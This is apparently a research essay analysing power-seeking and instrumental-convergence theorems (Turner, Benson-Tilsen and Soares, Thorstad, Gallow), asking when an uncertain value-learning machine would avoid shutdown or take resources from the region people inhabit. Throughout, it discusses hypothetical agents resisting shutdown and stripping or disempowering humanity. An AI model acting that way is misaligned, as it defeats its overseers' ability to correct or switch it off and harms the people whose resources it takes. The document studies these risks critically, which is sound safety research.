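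Theorem A.13 applies to every such procedure. If $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, and the swaps that produce the copies leave the full menu of options unchanged, then $B$ has at least an $n$-to-one majority in every orbit. The reason is that permuting the outcomes in an option and the utilities in the same way leaves its expected utility unchanged. Suppose the procedure favours $A$ under $\mathbf{u}$, and let $\phi$ be a swap that turns $A$ into part of $B$. Then

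$$p(A \mid \phi\cdot\mathbf{u}) = p(\phi\cdot A \mid \mathbf{u}) \leq p(B \mid \mathbf{u}) < p(A \mid \mathbf{u}) = p(\phi\cdot A \mid \phi\cdot\mathbf{u}) \leq p(B \mid \phi\cdot\mathbf{u})$$

The two equalities come from applying the swap to both the options and the utilities. The first and last inequalities hold because $\phi\cdot A$ is part of $B$, and the middle one is the assumption that the procedure favours $A$. Together, these steps show that the procedure favours $B$ after the swap.

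Proposition A.11 lists seven procedures that have the same majority, including the four in the table, an agent that draws a few options at random and picks the best, and a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction of options. The theorem covers the quantiliser provided that it initially gives all options the same weight. It doesn't cover a quantiliser that gives more weight to options people usually choose, because that quantiliser's choice depends on something other than expected utility.

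A machine that has finished learning can act on the average of its value hypotheses, which makes it an EU-determined chooser whose input is the averaged utility function. With average reward, and after the person has reached for the off switch, the corridor machine's averaged utilities are 0.69 for shutdown, 0.31 for job A and 0 for the other two jobs. These numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in twelve ways, and nine of them make entering the better choice. The machine's actual utilities are one of the other three assignments, so it shuts down.

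### The person's values as the input

The designers of a value learner want its choice to depend on another input, the values of the person it serves. Those values affect what the person does, and the machine updates on what it sees and then chooses. If $v$ stands for her actual values and $e$ for the evidence she gives, the whole procedure is

$$p(X \mid v) = \sum_e P(e \mid v)\, p(X \mid e)$$

Suppose she wants the corridor machine to end up in a particular one of the four places, and she points at one of them. She points at the right one with probability 70% and at each of the others with probability 10%. The machine uses these probabilities and starts by assigning 25% to each place. After she points, it assigns 70% to the place she pointed at and goes there.

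The machine shuts down with probability 70% if she wants shutdown, and enters with probability 90% if she wants a particular job. Swapping her wish for shutdown with a wish for any of the three jobs therefore changes its more likely choice from shutdown to entering, and theorem 3.6 gives a three-to-one majority for entering.

The designers should want this majority. It means that the machine would go through the door for three other people, who each want a job done, without implying that it would do so for the person who wants it off. A good value learner is retargetable by design, because one that wasn't would ignore what people wanted. Turner and Tadepalli allow for this. Their list of cases where their results are not concerning begins with an AI aligned with human interests, such as a robot mapmaker that ought to prevent its own deactivation. They add that nobody yet understands how to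 align highly intelligent agents.

The count would be more worrying if the machine could easily act on permuted values by mistake. Thorstad argues that an agent that is good, if imperfect, at learning values is unlikely to do so. He imagines choosing whether to help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and gives these outcomes values of 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three-quarters of the permutations favour a crime, but he doesn't think he could easily have had such values, and adding more possible crimes barely changes that.

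The number of bad options matters if adding more of them makes the learner more likely to err. The person who wants shutdown points at the wrong place 30% of the time. If that total stays the same when there are six jobs, the machine is no more likely to enter by mistake. If each new job adds a 10% chance of a wrong signal, the machine enters by mistake 60% of the time. Thorstad's argument is convincing if the total stays the same, but the theorem doesn't determine whether it would for a real learner.

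Turner's dissertation answers a similar objection, that a very intelligent AI would know what people wanted. He replies that it might know and still not do it, unless its aims match human values. A working value learner does act on this knowledge, because what it knows about the person's values determines its choice. Thorstad's confidence in learning therefore applies more easily to a value learner than to a machine that merely understands people.

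### A lopsided prior

The pointing example also relied on the machine's equal starting probabilities. Suppose that, for safety, the designers put 91% on shutdown and 3% on each job. If the person points at job A, the machine compares 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.021 for job A with 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.091 for shutdown, so it shuts down. Like the stubborn chooser, it does the same thing wherever she points, so it can no longer be retargeted from shutdown to work.

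With a smaller imbalance, such as 40% on shutdown and 20% on each job, the machine still goes wherever she points. If the jobs share the remaining probability equally, any prior above 70% on shutdown makes it shut down wherever she points, and any prior below about 4.5% makes it enter wherever she points. More evidence can correct a lopsided prior, unless the prior on the option she points at is zero. If she points at job A twice, independently, the odds of job A against shutdown rise by a factor of 49, enough to overcome the initial odds of about 30 to one against it.

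This doesn't contradict theorem A.13, which permutes the averaged utility function. That function already includes the effect of the prior, whereas here the person's values change while the prior stays fixed. A machine can therefore be retargetable through its internal utilities even if a person can't retarget it by showing it what she wants.

Timing can have the same effect as a lopsided prior. Turner's dissertation describes a game in which an AI does not know its objective until a person communicates it. Until then, the AI maximises its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. If the corridor machine had to choose before the person pointed, it would make the same choice for all four people, based on its prior.

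### Which values are admissible

Condition 2 of definition 3.5 requires every permuted input to be in $\Theta$. This can exclude many of the permutations if $\Theta$ contains only values that a person might recognisably have. The restriction may be easy to overlook for reward functions, since one can write down any list of numbers. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) restates the theorem for lists of rewards and keeps the condition.

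The values of Thorstad's four outcomes can be arranged in 24 ways, 18 of which favour a crime. If $\Theta$ contains only the arrangements that put helping the old lady first, six members of the orbit lie inside $\Theta$, and all six favour helping. Swapping the values of helping and robbing then gives an input outside $\Theta$, so the procedure fails condition 2. The majority for crime also disappears, because the theorem counts only the members of the orbit inside $\Theta$.

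In the corridor, if nobody could most want job C, the majority for entering falls from 3:1 to 2:1. Excluding job B as well leaves an even split. If instead nobody would most want the machine to be off for ever, every admissible input favours entering. The theorem works for any choice of $\Theta$, so a particular choice needs separate support, such as evidence about what people value.

The same problem arises with designers. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that turning a desirable reward function into many undesirable ones does not show which function designers will choose. At most, it shows that they need to use some judgement.

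### Turner's later reservations

Turner now gives much less weight to these theorems. The 2022 paper already warns in a footnote that it uses "reward function" loosely, because an agent trained with a reward doesn't necessarily try to maximise that reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he argues that reward in modern reinforcement learning is a tool for controlling how strongly each update changes a network. He says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he mistakenly thought of AI systems as reward maximisers.

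The essay quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope on why counting can mislead. They consider a network trained to add four-digit numbers. Of all the functions that fit its training examples perfectly, only a tiny fraction get even half of the other problems right. From this count, we would expect the network to fail on new problems, but in practice such networks succeed, because training does not pick at random among the functions that fit.

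Turner still thinks the theorems reveal something interesting about a system's internal utility functions, as opposed to the optimal policies for a reward function. An explicit value learner chooses by an internal utility function, the average of its value hypotheses, so his objection about reward and training does not rule out applying the theorems to it. Belrose and Pope's objection still matters, because the learner's utility function depends on its prior and evidence and so is not drawn at random from an orbit either.

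## Resource taking by an agent indifferent to a region

The theorems so far count permuted goals, and none covers taking resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove, without counting goals, that an agent will take resources from any part of the world it is indifferent to, provided it can use them elsewhere. Because their theorem concerns one utility function at a time, it can apply to an uncertain machine without any assumption of symmetry, as long as the average of the machine's value hypotheses meets the theorem's conditions. Thorstad names the paper as an exception among power-seeking theorems because it doesn't build on Turner and colleagues' model.

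### Regions and lunches

The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions. At each time step the agent picks an action for every region, and a region's next state depends only on its current state and the action the agent takes there. After a finite number of steps the agent halts, and its utility is a sum over the regions' final states:

$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the final state of region $i$, and $U_i$ gives a number to each state that region could be in.

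Regions affect one another only through resources. The agent divides a common stock of resources among the regions, and its actions in a region depend on what it has allocated there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources include energy, matter and technology. The model can represent space travel by making the agent's actions in a distant region ineffective until it has spent the resources needed to get there.

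The theorems use five definitions:

- An action is null if it produces no new resources.
- The agent is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ has the same value for every state of that region.
- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region that returns everything it uses at every step and produces something new in at least one step.
- A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.
- A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy for the other regions if it uses only resources that the strategy does not need there.

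Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate cheap lunches with solar panels, which take energy to make and later generate that much back. Their formal definition is stricter and excludes this example, because a newly built panel has not yet generated the energy used to make it.

### Three theorems

By Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to a region, and the region contains a cheap lunch compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy takes a non-null action there. If the compatible strategy already takes such an action, the theorem holds. Otherwise, the agent can add the lunch to that strategy. The lunch uses only idle resources and returns all of them, so the agent can still do everything it had planned elsewhere. The other regions end up in the same states as before, and the final state of this region doesn't affect utility, so the new strategy is also optimal.

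The agent might still leave region $i$ alone, since both strategies are optimal. Theorem 2 rules this out when the resources are useful. Let $u$ be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without taking anything from region $i$. If a compatible cheap lunch in region $i$ would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that is worth more than $u$, then every optimal strategy takes a non-null action in region $i$. Region $i$ contributes the same utility either way, so a strategy with only null actions there, which gets at most $u$ from the other regions, is worse than taking the lunch and carrying out the plan.

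Theorem 3 allows the agent to care about the region to a limited extent. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of region $i$, and let $b$ be the plan that the lunch makes possible elsewhere. If

$$U(b) > u + \Delta_i$$

then every optimal strategy again takes a non-null action in region $i$. At worst, the lunch turns the region from its best state into its worst, which costs $\Delta_i$, and the plan gains more than that.

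A single non-null action is enough to satisfy all three theorems, so they don't show that the agent takes all of the region's resources. Thorstad also finds the first two unsurprising. He cares little about the welfare of coffee beans, for example, and grinds them every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares largely agree, writing that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's arguments obvious.

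The theorems are more useful for showing that anyone who expects a powerful, indifferent agent to leave people alone would have to argue that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this implausible, since a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and has about 10⁸ joules stored in its biomass. Space contains far more energy than the Earth, but that isn't reason enough for the agent to spare the Earth, because it can take both. They expect such an agent to trade with people only while trade brings in more resources than force would.

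### The Bit Universe

In the paper's worked example, each region of the universe has $m$ bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disorder). At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Its utility is the sum, over all regions, of the number of 1s at the end multiplied by the region's weight $w_i$. Burning a bit is a free lunch because it requires no energy.

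Suppose people live in region $h$, the agent gives that region a weight of 0, and every other region has a positive weight. If at least $m$ bits elsewhere start as 0, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in $h$, or all but one. Consider a strategy that leaves at least two bits in $h$ unburned. If some bit elsewhere is still 0, the agent could burn one of the unburned bits and use the energy to set that bit to 1. If no bit elsewhere is still 0, the agent must have burned a bit elsewhere, because $h$ supplied at most $m-2$ units of energy, too few to set all the zeros to 1. It could have burned one of the unburned bits in $h$ instead, and burned another to set the spared bit to 1 if necessary. Either change would increase its utility.

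If $h$ has a positive weight, the agent's choice also depends on the bits' initial values. Suppose there are only three bits, in regions with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and they start as 1, 0 and 0. The agent wants to set the third bit to 1 and must burn one of the other bits for the energy. Burning the first bit would leave a total value of 3, while burning the second would leave 4, because the second bit is worth nothing as a 0 even though its region has a higher weight.

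With any positive weight on $h$, an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 there, because if there were two, the agent could burn one and use the energy to set the other to 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares slightly overstate the result when they conclude that "whatever *A*'s values are, it does not leave region *h* alone", where *A* is the agent. If every bit in $h$ starts as a 1 and no other region has a higher weight, the agent has nothing to gain by changing any of them. This exception matters for a machine that learns from people, because people have usually arranged the places they live in to suit themselves.

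### Averaging the weights

An uncertain machine has several utility functions to weigh, a design that the entry *value learning*, on the forum LessWrong, traces to a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey. Let $p_j$ be the probability of value hypothesis $j$, and suppose utility is a sum over regions under every hypothesis. If the machine will learn nothing further, it ranks strategies by their average utility:

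$$\bar U(s) = \sum_j p_j \sum_i U_i^j(s_i) = \sum_i \Big( \sum_j p_j\, U_i^j(s_i) \Big)$$

The average is also a sum over regions, so all three theorems apply to it. The quantity to check in theorem 3 is $\bar\Delta_i$, the gap between the best and worst states of region $i$ on the averaged numbers.

For example, suppose region $h$ has one bit, currently a 1. The machine believes this bit's weight is 0 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2, so the average is 1. The universe has one other bit, currently a 0, whose weight the machine knows. If the other bit's weight is 2, burning the bit in $h$ to set the other bit to 1 loses 1 on average and gains 2, so theorem 3 applies and the machine burns it. If the other bit's weight is 0.5, the machine leaves the bit in $h$ alone, although there is an 80% chance that burning it would be right. More generally, if the weight of the bit in $h$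 is 5 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the machine burns it whenever the gain exceeds $5p$.

If both bits start as 0, the machine burns the one that would be worth less as a 1 and uses the energy to set the other to 1. If the bit outside $h$ has weight 2, the machine burns the bit in $h$. If the bit outside $h$ has weight 0.5, the machine burns it and sets the bit in $h$ to 1, so it takes resources from outside the region where people live and uses them there.

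Theorem 3's condition is sufficient but not necessary for the machine to take resources from $h$. Suppose $h$ has two bits, a 1 and a 0, and the only bit elsewhere is a 0 with a weight of 1.5. The average weight of $h$ is still 1, so $\bar\Delta_h$ is 2, which is more than the 1.5 to be gained, and the condition fails. The machine nevertheless burns the 0 in $h$ to set the bit elsewhere to 1, because a 0 contributes nothing to the total. Burning the bit elsewhere to set the 0 in $h$ to 1 would gain only 1.

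Averaging can also create indifference where there was none. Suppose a machine is unsure whether people want a wood left standing or cleared. It gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, and under each, the preferred state is worth 5 and the other 0. Both states then average 2.5, so the machine is indifferent to the wood, and by theorem 2 it will cut the trees down if the timber has any use elsewhere. In general, $\bar\Delta_i$ can't exceed the average of the gaps under the separate hypotheses, but it can be much smaller. Here it is 0, while the gap under each hypothesis is 5.

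Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that could lead an agent to disempower humanity, one for each side of theorem 3's inequality. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent assigns too little disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment, so $\bar\Delta_h$ is too small. In rapid swamping, achievable gains on some other goal are large enough to outweigh even a substantial disvalue. He argues that some misalignment is likely but that no one has shown it would be this severe.

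Swamping can happen in the Bit Universe if resources open up new regions. Suppose the energy from the bit in $h$ is just enough to reach a distant region with 240 bits, all set to 0 and each with a weight of only 0.05. The machine can then burn half of them to set the other half to 1, for a total value of 6. The bit in $h$ is worth less than that even if its weight is 5, so the machine would burn the bit in $h$ no matter how sure it became that people cared about that bit.

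Thorstad suggests simple ways to make such trades less attractive. One is to multiply an act's utility by the agent's estimate of the probability that people would judge the act non-catastrophic. In the example, suppose that people would judge burning the bit catastrophic only if its weight is 5. The probability is then 0.8, which reduces the act's utility from 6 to 4.8, and the machine still burns the bit. He also suggests ignoring any act for which this probability falls below a threshold, which works better here. With a threshold of 0.9, the machine leaves the bit alone. Theorem 3 would not apply to this machine, because it would no longer simply maximise a sum over regions. However, it would get the 0.8 from the same posterior, so a posterior that gave too little probability to the weight of 5 would weaken this safeguard too.

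### The region people occupy

Hypotheses about human values are largely about what happens to people, their homes and the things around them, so they should differ most about region $h$. Few will assign the same value to every state of $h$, and unless their differences cancel, as they did for the wood, the machine won't be indifferent to it. Theorem 2 is therefore least likely to apply to $h$. When it doesn't apply, theorem 3 requires a gain large enough to outweigh what the machine expects to lose in $h$.

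People also leave more evidence about their values in the places where they act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) presents an algorithm that uses this evidence. In one simulated room, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The robot sees only the room as she left it. The algorithm considers all the ways she could have moved through the room and finds the reward function that best explains the state she left it in. An intact vase is much more likely if she was avoiding it, so the algorithm puts a negative weight on broken vases and the robot goes around the vase.

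In another test, the robot can put batteries into a toy train. Alice started with two batteries, and now one is left and the train is still running. The algorithm infers that she wanted the train to run, so the robot uses the last battery to keep it running. Two rival methods that penalise the robot for changing its surroundings can't do this unless the task reward includes the train. People sometimes want resources taken from the region they occupy, and the region model permits this too.

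The same algorithm fails if the vase is somewhere Alice would never have walked. None of her plausible routes would have broken it, so its survival is not evidence of whether she cares. The algorithm therefore gives broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot breaks this one by walking through it. Shah and colleagues note that this happens only if the robot knows where Alice started. If she might have started anywhere, some of her possible routes would have broken the vase, so its survival is informative again.

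A Bayesian machine would make the same mistake if its prior gave the vase little value, because evidence that is equally likely under every hypothesis leaves the prior unchanged. It would then be close to indifferent to regions where people haven't yet acted. This indifference may be correct for a barren asteroid. If every hypothesis gives the same value to all the asteroid's states, the average does too, and theorem 2 predicts that the machine will mine it whenever the material is useful. Most people would presumably approve. But the machine could also be indifferent to a region that people care about, if they have had no occasion to show that they do.

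### Are human preferences independent of the agent's?

To apply their Bit Universe example to real people, Benson-Tilsen and Soares add the premise that an agent like the one in the example is unlikely to satisfy human preferences, because these are "complicated and independent of the preferences of *A*". Thorstad objects that the theorems don't support this claim and that the paper doesn't argue for it in enough detail. He adds that designers choose the weights, so they could easily give $h$ a large one, and the agent would then move resources into the region where people live.

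His first objection is right, but the second makes the designers' job sound too easy. A large weight on $h$ helps only if the 1s stand for things people want. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses a proposal for a system that maximises positive human emotions, as recognised from faces, voices and body language. Soares expects this system to produce mostly easily made animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. Giving more weight to the region where people live would only put more of the figures there.

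Value learning is meant to make the independence claim false by making the machine's preferences depend on what people do. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the theorems, calls building human values into utility functions the most obvious way to avoid harmful goals. Suppose something knocks the bit in $h$ out of place and the machine watches whether people repair it. It expects a repair with 80% probability if the bit's weight is 5 and 5% probability if the weight is 0. If people repair the bit, the probability that its weight is 5 rises from 20% to 80%, and the average weight rises from 1 to 4, so the machine will no longer burn it for a gain of 2. If they don't repair it, the average weight falls to 0.25.

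Independence would hold only if a repair were equally likely under both hypotheses, as it is when nothing ever disturbs the bit. So for a working value learner, the paper's conclusion about people does not follow from the Bit Universe, at least for the things the agent has evidence about.

Partial dependence may not be enough, though. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes that a person cares about. All the attributes compete for limited resources. Their first theorem shows that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. They also give conditions under which the person's loss is unlimited if the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

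Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose each attribute has a minimum of 0 and the system starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. If it maximises only revenue and engagement, it ends with about 7.1 for each and 0 for the other two. The total may rise as high as 20 along the way, when all four are at 5, but it finishes at about 14.1. The system's objective was not independent of the person's utility, because it included two of the four attributes.

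Uncertainty helps in this example. Suppose the system gives a 20% probability to the hypothesis that diversity and well-being matter as much as the other two attributes, and otherwise thinks they don't matter at all. Each then has an average weight of 0.2. The best state on these weights has about 6.9 each for revenue and engagement and 1.4 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of about 16.6, slightly more than at the start. Because the limit is on squares, keeping a small amount of each neglected attribute only slightly reduces the other two. Uncertainty helps less in the Bit Universe, where burning one bit always provides enough energy to set one bit elsewhere. An agent there would still burn a bit with an average weight of 0.2 if it could use the energy to set a bit worth 0.3.

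If no hypothesis includes an attribute, the attribute's average weight is 0 whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the hypotheses. Soares says that a safe value learner would have to notice possibly relevant dimensions that its training data give no information about, and ask about them. How to do this is an open problem. He imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether happy-looking people need to have brains only long after the programmers have lost interest.

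### Limits of the region model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares list two main limits of their work. The first is that their agent always finds the best strategy, so it would have to be more or less omniscient. The theorems therefore don't show when a real algorithm with limited computing power would start to take resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser to strip the same regions of resources if it could work out how, but they argue this only informally. A value learner with limited computing power might also fail to work out what people's behaviour implies about their values, and its average weights could then be wrong even if its evidence was good.

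The second limit is that the agent stands outside its environment, which makes self-preservation awkward to model because no region contains the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a workaround in which certain states of certain regions restrict the agent to actions that have no effect, but they call such solutions somewhat ad hoc. The separation also obscures the fact that the people a value learner learns from live in region $h$, so taking resources there could destroy its source of evidence. Unless the agent expects to learn nothing more, being able to ask these people questions would give it a further reason to leave the region intact.

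Separate regions are also a simplification, as the paper acknowledges, since real physics has no such boundaries. Human values may not divide by region either. A reservoir in one region might be worth keeping only if the town downstream in another region still exists. If one of the machine's hypotheses includes this kind of dependence, its average utility may no longer be a sum over regions, and theorem 3 doesn't apply as it stands.

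## When a claim about most permutations holds for one posterior

Suppose a machine that is uncertain about its values can either shut down or stay on, and if it stays on it ends up with a cherry or an apple. Its posterior gives 80% to a hypothesis with utilities of 10 for shutdown, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. The other 20% goes to a hypothesis with utilities of 0 for shutdown, 10 for the cherry and 5 for the apple. Shutdown is best only under the first hypothesis, so it has an 80% chance of being best.

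Relabelling the outcomes produces six versions of this posterior. In each, one outcome is best with probability 80% and another with probability 20%. Shutdown's probability of being best is 80% in two versions, 20% in two and zero in two. Staying on is therefore more likely to be best in four of the six, the kind of majority that the theorem on optimal policies predicts. But this machine has one of the two posteriors in which shutdown is best with probability 80%. Averaged over its hypotheses, shutdown is worth 8, the cherry 6 and the apple 1, so the machine shuts down.

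An engineer who thinks the machine is equally likely to have any of the six posteriors can turn the count into a two-thirds probability that staying on is best. The machine can't do the same, because it acts on the one posterior it has.

### Symmetric and nearly symmetric posteriors

A claim about most permutations also holds for a single posterior if it is symmetric enough. This condition follows from Turner and colleagues' swap argument, but the derivation below is not theirs.

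Let $S$ be the set of reward functions that make some option in the smaller branch optimal, and let $L$ be the set that make some option in the larger branch optimal. Let $\phi$ be an involution that turns the smaller branch's options into options in the larger branch and leaves any options outside the two branches unchanged. Swapping the rewards in this way turns every reward function in $S$ into one in $L$. So if $\mathcal{D}$ is the machine's posterior and $\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}$ is the same posterior after the swap,

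$$\mathcal{D}(S) \;\leq\; (\phi\cdot\mathcal{D})(L)$$

If the swap leaves the posterior unchanged, the right-hand side equals $\mathcal{D}(L)$, so the larger branch is at least as likely to be optimal as the smaller one.

A single swap is enough to meet the condition. Suppose the corridor machine maximises average reward, and each of its hypotheses rewards only one of the four places where it can end up. Its posterior gives 35% to shutdown, 35% to job A, 20% to job B and 10% to job C. Swapping shutdown with job A leaves the posterior unchanged, so the condition holds even though jobs B and C have different probabilities. Entering the corridor is optimal with probability 65%.

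Exact symmetry is a lot to ask of a posterior, but the result degrades gradually. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If the distance between $\mathcal{D}$ and $\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}$ is at most $\delta$, then

$$\mathcal{D}(L) \;\geq\; \mathcal{D}(S) - \delta$$

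Sometimes the gap is exactly $\delta$. Suppose the machine with the fruit gives 55% probability to utilities of (10, 5, 0) for shutdown, the cherry and the apple, and 45% to (5, 10, 0). Swapping shutdown with the cherry exchanges the two percentages, so $\delta$ is 0.1. Shutdown is best with probability 55% and staying on with probability 45%, a gap of 0.1. The apple is never best, so including it doesn't make staying on more likely to be best, and a slight asymmetry between shutdown and the cherry is enough to favor shutdown.

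Extra options provide a margin when they do have a chance of being best. Suppose the swap leaves the larger branch's extra options alone, and let $m$ be the probability that one of them is best. Ignoring ties, the bound improves to

$$\mathcal{D}(L) \;\geq\; \mathcal{D}(S) + m - \delta$$

so the larger branch is still at least as likely to be optimal whenever $m$ is at least $\delta$. If the corridor machine gives 40% to shutdown, 25% to job A, 20% to job B and 15% to job C, then swapping shutdown with job A gives a $\delta$ of 0.15, while $m$ is 0.35. Entering is optimal with probability 60%, although shutdown is the single likeliest place.

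The 80% and 20% posterior is as far from symmetric as possible. Swapping shutdown with either fruit produces two hypotheses that the machine gives zero probability, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound rules nothing out. Even where the bound is useful, it concerns the chance that a branch contains the best option, and the branch more likely to contain it need not have the higher expected reward.

### Permuted values and errors in training

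Thorstad's main objection to the theorems is that facts about permuted values are motivationally inert, meaning that we can't use them to predict how an agent will behave with the values it has. In his example, an agent that values shutdown most still shuts down, whatever it would do if its values were swapped.

In his 2024 working paper, Thorstad also considers an agent that is unsure about reward. Such an agent maximises expected reward given its credences. Those credences already include all of its uncertainty, so it has no reason to consider permuted rewards separately. He concludes that claims about most permutations are "behaviorally irrelevant" when we read them as claims about a fixed agent.

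The example of the machine with the fruit supports his point. A symmetric posterior is a partial exception, because the agent then already considers the permuted hypotheses and gives them the same probabilities as the originals. Even then, counting permutations only reveals something that was already true of the posterior.

Thorstad considers but rejects another reading of the count, as a claim about how the agent came to have its values. On this reading, an agent that seeks shutdown does so by luck. If its designers or training environment had been slightly different, it could easily have ended up with permuted values, most of which favour staying on. Anyone who trains many such agents should therefore expect many of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad presents this as the most natural way to understand Turner and colleagues' concern, but he doubts that an agent with a reasonable capacity for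 learning values could easily have acquired permuted ones.

The reply to the charge of inertness is right that permutations matter if they describe errors that training could make, but how much they matter depends on how often training fails. Suppose designers want the corridor machine to value shutdown most, and training succeeds 95% of the time. When it fails, the machine is equally likely to get any member of the orbit. With average reward, three-quarters of these favour entering, so the probability that the machine enters is 3.75%. With a hundred jobs behind the door instead of three, it would be about 4.95%. Adding jobs can't raise the risk above the 5% failure rate in this model, and the theorem doesn't estimate that rate.

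Known errors also don't look like random draws from an orbit. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value collecting keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, and then deforested places where they weren't. Each agent pursued something that had been correlated with success in training, whereas a random permutation would have been just as likely to make the first agent value something unrelated to success, such as a patch of floor.

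This kind of error could make power-seeking rarer or more common than we would expect from the count. Keys open chests, so the first agent's mistake was to hoard a resource. Thorstad replies that no known case is nearly as severe as arguments for catastrophe require, and that many cases depend on very simple systems.

The corresponding mistakes for a machine that learns its values are in its prior or its model of how people behave. The orbit count would describe the effects of these mistakes well only if they spread probability evenly over permuted hypotheses.

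### Redrawing the states

Whether a posterior is symmetric also depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad easily changes the number of states by replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a network of harmless sleeping states in which an agent can move from any state to any other in one step. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room, so Thorstad can conclude from the every-discount-rate theorem that most reward functions favour entering it.

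Suppose someone knows nothing about the corridor machine's values and spreads probability evenly over the states where it might most like to end up. Replacing the shutdown state with a hundred different sleep states then cuts the probability that entering is best from 75% to about 3%. Both distributions are symmetric over their own lists of states, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one list over the other.

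A machine with a definite posterior doesn't face this choice. Suppose it gives 25% to sleep and 25% to each of the three jobs, and its sleep hypothesis values all hundred kinds of sleep equally. Then entering is best with probability 75%, however finely someone divides up sleep. Thorstad's way of comparing the branches would swap the three jobs with three kinds of sleep, which would turn the sleep hypothesis into one that values the three jobs and the other 97 kinds of sleep. The machine gives no probability to that hypothesis or to the other swapped ones, so $\delta$ is 1 and the majority for Dreamland does not carry over.

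The count is just as sensitive to whether values attach to a final state or to a whole history. Suppose the machine makes one choice a day for ten days. On the first day it either shuts down or stays on. On each of the next nine days it presses one of three buttons, which select job A, B or C if the machine is on and do nothing if it is off. If no two outcomes have the same utility, the share of permuted utility functions that favour staying on is as follows:

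| What the utilities attach to | Outcomes after shutting down | Outcomes after staying on | Share favouring staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's situation on the last day | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| The full record of jobs done | 1 | 19,683 | 19,683/19,684 |
| The full record of buttons pressed | 19,683 | 19,683 | 1/2 |

Recording every button press turns the process into a tree in which only one route leads to each state. From the second day on, every state has the same number of branches. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, a state's POWER depends only on the shape of the tree ahead of it. All states on a given day therefore have equal POWER, including those where the machine is off.

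The even split fits a system that can always add another line of text to a record, whatever else happens in the world. It doesn't fit an ordinary shutdown, because a machine that is off can't press buttons. A security camera might record everything a robot does, but once someone has destroyed the robot, its choices no longer affect the recording.

Another objection is that adding a record shouldn't change what anyone values. If the machine's hypotheses concerned only the last day, they still do after someone adds the record, so the chance that staying on is best doesn't change. Permuting the full records gives a different answer because it creates hypotheses under which it matters which dead button the machine pressed.

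Few people would care about dead buttons, but they often care how something came about. They might want job A done only if the machine had permission, and then two histories with the same final state would have different values. A list of final states can't express that preference, while the full record of button presses includes many distinctions that don't matter to anyone. We therefore have to know something about the values in question before we can decide which swaps to consider.

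### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests instrumental convergence by giving a superintelligent agent, Sia, randomly chosen desires. He models these desires as a function that assigns a number to each of finitely many ways the world could be. In most of his results, the description of a world includes what Sia chose, so no two acts can lead to the same world. He calls decisions modeled this way grand world decisions, and defends the approach by arguing that Sia might care about the act itself. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π may not want to stop to disempower humanity.

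Gallow makes three assumptions about the observer's probabilities:

- The expected value of Sia's desires is the same in every world.
- The distribution for each world is symmetric about that common mean, so a given amount above it is as likely as the same amount below.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much she likes the others.

These assumptions don't imply permutation symmetry, because one world's value can be much more uncertain than another's. They are still enough to prove that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. In a grand world decision with $n$ acts, she also has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of choosing each act.

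Applied to the corridor machine, these results put limits on the chance that entering is best. Treat shutdown and the three jobs as four plans. Shutdown can't be best more than half the time, since it would have to beat job A, and it must be best at least one-eighth of the time. Entering therefore contains the best plan with a probability between 50% and 87.5%. The following figures are calculations for the corridor and do not come from Gallow's paper. They start from four independent normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, and change one thing at a time:

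| Change to the distribution | Chance that entering is best |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Shutdown's value is certain to equal the mean | 87.5% |
| Shutdown's standard deviation is ten times as large | 53% |
| The three jobs always have the same value as each other | 50% |
| Shutdown's mean is one standard deviation higher | 45% |

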